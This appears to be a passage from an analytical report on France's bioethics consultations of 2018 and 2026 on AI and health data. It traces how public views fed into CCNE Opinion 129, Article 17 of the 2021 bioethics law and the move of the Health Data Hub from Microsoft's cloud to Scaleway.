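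### A payer that checks whether patients take their medicine

At the hearings, organisations described how several of these fears could combine. A payer, either the public health insurance system or a complementary insurer (*mutuelle*), could obtain data on how patients use their treatments. It could then reimburse patients less if they do not take what the doctor prescribed, or change their contributions or the range of care it covers.

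France had already tried something similar for sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops at night. Patients can wear a mask attached to a machine that keeps their airways open. Two ministerial orders of 2013 put all new users under remote monitoring. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Remboursement de PCC* reported that the public insurer could reduce or stop reimbursement if patients used the machine for less than three hours a day over several consecutive weeks. The machine sent this usage data automatically, according to the same newspaper's *Apnée du sommeil*.

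The CNIL, the data protection authority, authorised the machines' suppliers to process the data in its *Délibération n° 2014-046 du 30 janvier 2014* (2014). Two associations took the scheme to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, which suspended it in February 2014 and annulled both orders in November. According to the Fédération des diabétiques' *Apnée du sommeil*, the court ruled that the law had not given ministers the power to make reimbursement depend on use. The ruling did not rest on privacy, so Parliament remained free to pass such a rule itself.

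Would the safeguards participants demanded prevent a payer from doing the same with, for example, tablets for high blood pressure? The payer could learn from pharmacy claims whether a patient had collected each box, or from a connected pillbox whether they had opened it.

Anonymisation would not prevent this, because a payer has to know who its patients are to reimburse them. Anonymising research databases would not change the payment files. A ban on selling data would stop the payer from buying records from an app company, but the payer already has its own claims files, and the maker of the pillbox could send its data for free.

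Consent would work only if patients could refuse without penalty. For example, a decree summarised in AP-HP's *Décret n° 2017-809 du 5 mai 2017* (2017) allows suppliers of devices for certain chronic illnesses to send data to the prescribing doctor and the insurer's medical control service, with the patient's agreement. If refusing meant losing reimbursement, most patients would presumably agree.

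The right to refuse a device would let patients keep the pillbox out of their homes, as long as refusal did not affect reimbursement, but it would have no effect on the pharmacy claims. None of these four safeguards, therefore, reliably prevents the practice the organisations feared.

A ban on the use itself would be more effective. French law has such a ban for the national online health record, under which nobody may demand information from the record as a condition of a contract, including one for complementary health insurance, even if the patient agrees. The penalty is a year in prison and a fine of €15,000, according to *Mon Espace Santé et mes données personnelles*, an ANS leaflet on the record. A similar ban on varying reimbursement according to whether patients take their medicine would apply wherever the data came from. Participants came close to this idea when they insisted that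 the use of data must not break the solidarity that health insurance is based on.

Fifteen people at Villers-lès-Nancy discussed whether those who deliberately do not take their treatment should lose their cover. The argument in favour was that untreated illness can lead to expensive complications and put others at risk. Participants objected that a penalty would punish people who were already ill, and that some patients stop because nobody has properly explained the risks of the treatment or because they live where it is hard to renew a prescription. Pharmacy claims and pillbox data do not show which of these reasons applies. ARS Grand Est recorded that the workshop preferred explanation and regular follow-up.

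The idea returned in January 2025, when the social security budget bill contained an article making cover for a medical device depend on proof of use. In *Amendement n° AS368*, Lebon and Monnet (2025) proposed deleting the article, and a committee of the Assemblée nationale adopted the amendment. Lebon and Monnet did not object to patients agreeing to share their usage data with the prescribing doctor, who could use it to adjust the treatment.

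### Why there were few legislative proposals

The CCNE said the discussion stayed general, and people said little about sharing data for research, because they lacked information. Regional participants said they did not know how their data was stored and used, or which laws applied. They wanted someone to explain the difference between a medical file, an insurer's records and the data from a phone app. The CCNE concluded that their two strongest demands were real freedom of choice, through a new foundation for consent, and safeguards to keep data from replacing human decisions or eroding privacy.

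Their requests about institutions were more concrete. Organisations at the hearings asked for the French storage system, the trusted third parties, and a national body to approve telemedicine applications that use video.

The CCNE's explanation is plausible, but the wording of its questions probably also encouraged broad answers. It asked website visitors to comment on four principles, which it expressed in broad phrases as short as "the ownership of data".

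The CCNE found only one contribution that mentioned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. The GDPR gives people rights that include having their data erased and moving it to another service. It began to apply on 25 May 2018, nearly four weeks after the website stopped taking contributions. On 14 May, the French Parliament had passed a law aligning national rules with it.

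## What became of the record: Opinion 129, the 2021 law and the 2026 consultation

Participants' views on AI and health data were not legally binding. The synthesis report only recorded them, and CCNE opinions are advice that the government and Parliament are free to ignore. Only a law creates duties, and the new bioethics law came three years after the consultation.

### Opinion 129

The CCNE's *Avis 129* (Opinion 129, 2018) came out less than four months after the synthesis report. In the introduction, the committee wrote that it was speaking for itself again after a neutral report. It merged the two digital themes into one chapter, "Numérique et santé" (digital technology and health), which sums up the consultation in two paragraphs. These mention fears of dehumanised care, misuse of data and unequal access, but not the questions about liability or the wish to store data in France.

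The chapter also drew on a working group that the CCNE's president had commissioned in spring 2018. The group's full report, written with CERNA, a French committee on the ethics of digital research, came out in November.

The CCNE was keener on the technology than most participants had been. It argued that underusing digital tools also harms patients, and that regulation blocking them would be unethical. It wanted as few new laws as possible and preferred flexible guidelines, which the Haute Autorité de santé could supervise. In one of its examples, a researcher pools patient data from many clinical trials. If patients who had suffered side effects withdrew their data more often than others, the treatment would look safer than it is.

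The CCNE asked Parliament to write one principle into law, the human guarantee (*garantie humaine*). People would regularly check the options algorithms propose, picking some cases deliberately and others at random. A patient or a professional could ask for a second opinion from a human doctor, remotely if necessary. The professional would still make the final decision, in discussion with the patient. According to the chapter's summary, anyone could also ask at any time to speak to a person who could give them all the information about their care.

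This was more precise than the public's demand that a doctor decide. In the earlier example of a program that classifies moles, random checks would include some moles the program had labelled benign. The second opinion is a weaker safeguard because someone must first doubt the result, and a plausible error may go unquestioned.

The CCNE also wanted patients to know beforehand that an algorithm would help with a medical decision, so that they could give informed consent. It cited a 2018 Constitutional Council ruling that required advance notice when an authority bases an individual decision on an algorithm. The CCNE asked that digital medicine not penalise people who cannot or do not use digital tools, many of whom are old, poor or migrants.

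Its proposal for an ethics committee on digital technology had the clearest result. The CCNE set up a pilot committee, the CNPEN, from 2020. A May 2024 decree turned it into the CCNEN, which began work in September 2025, according to the CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026), the synthesis report on the latest consultation.

The CCNE proposed no liability provisions for the new law. It wrote in Opinion 129 that the existing rules, including those on defective products, still dealt fairly well with damage caused by digital tools, and that any new compensation scheme should be European. Yet it had put AI up for debate partly because the product rules were poorly suited to it, and participants' question about who is responsible for an error remained open.

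### Article 17 of the 2021 law

Article 17 of the bioethics law of 2 August 2021 deals with AI. It added article L. 4001-3 to the public health code, which covers medical devices whose algorithms have learned from large amounts of data. In French Business Law's translation, a professional who decides to use such a device for prevention, diagnosis or treatment must ensure that the patient has been informed and, where appropriate, told of the resulting interpretation. The other professionals concerned must also know that the device is being used and have access to the patient's data and the results. Designers must ensure that users can understand how the algorithm works.

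Earlier drafts were stricter. *Amendement No 1469* (Berta, 2020), by the bill's rapporteur in the Assemblée nationale, proposed that patients be informed "beforehand" and that the algorithm's actions and the data it used be traceable. Deputies adopted this wording, and a year later they adopted a new version, *Amendement No 1042* (Berta, 2021), which kept "beforehand" but replaced traceability with access to the data and results for professionals. The final article has neither traceability nor the word "beforehand". A patient who learns about the algorithm afterwards can no longer object to it.

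Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin* presented article 17 as writing the human guarantee into law, and quoted a lawyer who said the aim was to keep humans in control of the machine. Article 17 only partly does this. It doesn't contain the phrase "human guarantee", reserve the final decision for a professional, or provide for random checks and second opinions. A doctor who told every patient about the algorithm and then followed all its recommendations would comply. A thesis, *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé*, describes the principle of human oversight as "necessary but not sufficient" as it stands.

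For the patient with the mole, the law still improves on what institutions had asked for in 2018, which was information before an invasive procedure. Classifying a mole is diagnosis, so the nurse must make sure the patient knows about the program even if the result is benign. But the duty falls on a professional who decides to use a medical device, so it does not protect someone at home who sends a photograph to a chatbot.

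According to *Retour sur les Assises Juridiques de la sante* (2023), a review by the law firm Simon Associés, Parliament also saw no need for a special liability regime, so professionals and hospitals answer for their faults under the ordinary rules, and producers can also be liable. These rules exclude the machine itself from liability, as participants had wanted, but do not settle when a doctor is at fault for following or overruling a program.

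The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages, has since made human oversight an explicit requirement for medical AI, which it classes as high-risk. It also imposes duties on data quality and transparency.

### How much came from the public

Article 17 resembles what participants asked for, but this does not prove that they influenced it, because others supported the same idea. Ethik-IA, a group concerned with the regulation of AI in health, also promoted the human guarantee, and deputies discussed it in hearings. In Opinion 129, the CCNE described a consensus, at least in France, that a human should make the final decision.

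For some other proposals, the CCNE named a source outside the consultation. It attributed the idea of a digital ethics committee in particular to the Villani report on AI, and the idea of a national health data platform to an announcement by the President of the Republic.

The disagreements between the committee and participants are more informative. Website visitors had asked for explicit consent to the use of their data. The CCNE suggested that Parliament might presume consent for uses in the public interest, as it does for organ donation, and thought this would make the data platform work more clearly and efficiently. Visitors had also wanted AI systems to be certified and inspected, but the CCNE urged the greatest restraint in making new rules. The consultation therefore probably strengthened a principle that already had powerful supporters, but it probably had less effect where participants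 lacked such support.

The public may have had more influence on the proposal on people without digital access, since unequal access is one of the few concerns mentioned in the CCNE's short summary of the consultation. Article 17 does not address digital access.

Some legal scholars objected that the CCNE had gone from hosting the debate to taking part in it. The committee's best defence is that it kept the two texts separate and said when it was speaking for itself, so readers can compare them and see where the committee departed from the public's views. The separation is less helpful to participants, because the same committee first decided how to summarise their arguments and then which ones to adopt.

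### Where the health data went

Participants who wanted French storage for health data did not get it at first. A law of July 2019 created the Health Data Hub (Plateforme des données de santé), a public body meant to give researchers access to health data, including the reimbursement records of the public health insurance system. In Opinion 129, the CCNE had supported such a platform, provided the rules for supplying, securing and using the data were clear.

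The planners chose Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, in February 2019, eight months after the CCNE published the synthesis report. A study that the Health Data Hub (2024) put online lists security, functions and performance, and cost and speed as the criteria. The government held no competitive tender, according to the journalist Leo Marchandon.

The CNIL refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset because American laws can apply outside the United States. If American law can compel a company to hand over data wherever it keeps them, a data centre in France gives little protection. Participants had asked for storage in France, but the protection they wanted also required a host not subject to foreign law.

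In 2020 the health minister, Olivier Véran, promised a new solution within 18 months, but it did not come. In December 2023 the CNIL accepted Microsoft as host for health insurance data. A deputy complained about both in a written question to the government, published by the Assemblée nationale. A 2024 law required operators that process sensitive data to use cloud providers with guarantees against access from outside the European legal framework. The government aimed to have a new host operating by summer 2026, according to ActuIA's *AI and Health Data*.

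In early February 2026, three ministers still had to decide whether to leave Microsoft's cloud in a single step. Guardans (2026) turned this decision into a teaching case in *Are We Ready?*. On 23 April, the Plateforme des données de santé (2026) announced that it had chosen Scaleway, a French company. It had compared several providers against more than 350 technical requirements, and none met all of its needs. Some security features still had to be built. Scaleway was already certified to host health data but was still seeking SecNumCloud, the national standard for sensitive public data, according to Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub*. That standard rules out access under non-European law.

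The Hub expects to start managing its own copy of the main national database between late 2026 and early 2027. Participants are therefore close to getting what they wished for, more than eight years later, but mainly because of pressure from the CNIL and the 2024 law on digital services.

Moving the Hub will not resolve the question of sovereignty for data that hospitals keep themselves. The state has spent €75 million on hospitals' data warehouses, but their hosting does not always have to meet the highest standard of sovereignty, according to a November review by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, reported in Boero's *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (2026). The court also endorsed the end of the Hub's role as the single point of access to university hospitals' data, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Plateforme des données de santé*.

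### The consultation of 2026

The CCNE held the next États généraux from 21 January to 25 May 2026. It again chose the themes itself, ten this time. It combined AI and health data into one theme and added three on the health system: restraint in medical treatment, prevention, and health in the overseas territories.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regional meetings | 271 | about 330 |
| People at the meetings | about 21,000 | about 20,000 |
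| Hearings | 154 | 118 |
| Written contributions | 64,985 | more than 350 |
| Members of the citizens' panel | 22 | 30 |
| Meetings on digital themes | 30 on AI, 21 on health data | 30 on both |
| Hearings on digital themes | 19 on AI, 34 on health data | 22 on both |

The sharp fall in written contributions reflects a change of method. People wrote to the CCNE by email or through its own site instead of posting arguments and voting on a dedicated website, though an opinion app called POL also collected several thousand responses. The digital themes took up a smaller share of the regional meetings than in 2018, even though chatbots had spread in the meantime. The regional forums chose the subjects, so that share is a poor measure of public interest.

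The CCNE addressed some of the criticisms of the 2018 consultation. An outside institution, the Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE), ran the new citizens' panel. But the CESE drew the members by lot from volunteers, and only 14% of those it contacted replied. This made the panel more prone to self-selection than the 2018 panel, which had excluded volunteers. The new panel studied genetic tests and how far doctors should go in treating patients, so, like the 2018 panel, it gave no opinion on AI or health data.

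The CCNE acknowledged that the participants were no more representative than before. Students, most of them in health subjects, made up 32% of participants in the regional meetings, and nearly all the meetings took place in towns. The 30 meetings on digital themes drew 2,151 people. Nine student events on the same themes drew 969, so if the CCNE counted these among the 30, students made up about 45% of the audience.

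The full committee had adopted the 2018 report as its own, but it did not adopt this one. A group led by a former member drafted the text, and the committee's president wrote that it was not an official position of the full committee. This partly separates the CCNE's role as host of the consultation from its role as adviser. However, each chapter ends with "lessons", which the group said were not CCNE positions either.

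The drafters found the results on AI largely comparable to those of 2018. Regional participants thought AI could improve diagnosis and save time, but only under strict human control, and they opposed using it to replace professionals. Dehumanisation was still the most widespread fear. Opinion may be stable, but the same regional forums organised the debates for a similarly self-selected public, which would also tend to produce similar results.

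Chatbots were the main new subject. Participants, especially secondary-school pupils, had strong reservations about using them for mental health, and those who had tried them had the strongest. The pupils said a chatbot could make someone feel safe and supported while deepening their distress. This objection carries more weight than those raised about robots in 2018, because it comes from experience, while the robots discussed then were mostly imagined.

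Most regional participants now expected digital technology to widen inequalities in health. It is unclear whether opinion has shifted since 2018, because the CCNE reported both hopes and fears about access that year without saying which prevailed. At the hearings, associations said about 16 million people in France have difficulty using digital tools for their care, and asked for alternatives such as a way to book appointments without the internet.

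At the hearings, several associations also reported that a growing number of patients receive the results of scans or other examinations that no professional has checked. One institution asked for a right to a decision made without AI. This right resembles the second opinion that the CCNE proposed in Opinion 129 and Parliament left out of article 17.

The once-hypothetical program that classifies moles now exists. Pharmacists and other non-dermatologist professionals can use skin cameras linked to AI, with a specialist giving an opinion remotely. One learned society objected that the studies behind these devices rely mostly on standardised images, and that the devices usually examine one mole where a dermatologist would check the whole skin. It said that some patients have surgery without a dermatologist verifying the result first. It wanted only dermatologists and centres where they work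 to be allowed to buy skin-mapping systems. Dermatologists stand to gain from such a rule, but that doesn't weaken the objection about evidence. The rule would also remove a possible route to care for patients with no dermatologist nearby.

The hearings exposed a new conflict between patients' control over their health data and its use in research. One proposal was to let patients remove old or irrelevant information from their national online health record, where they can't delete what others have entered. Another institution wanted a national register of rare diseases, because current rules prevent researchers from linking data and lead them to collect the same information twice. Liability was also unresolved, and the CCNEN asked for a clear division of responsibilities between doctors and developers.

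In its lessons on AI, the report questions whether human control is realistic when technology changes so fast, and suggests that training professionals and the public to judge AI critically may matter more. Participants had also asked for training, but in addition to human control. A well-trained doctor is more likely to notice a program's mistake, but only if they have the time and authority to check its results.
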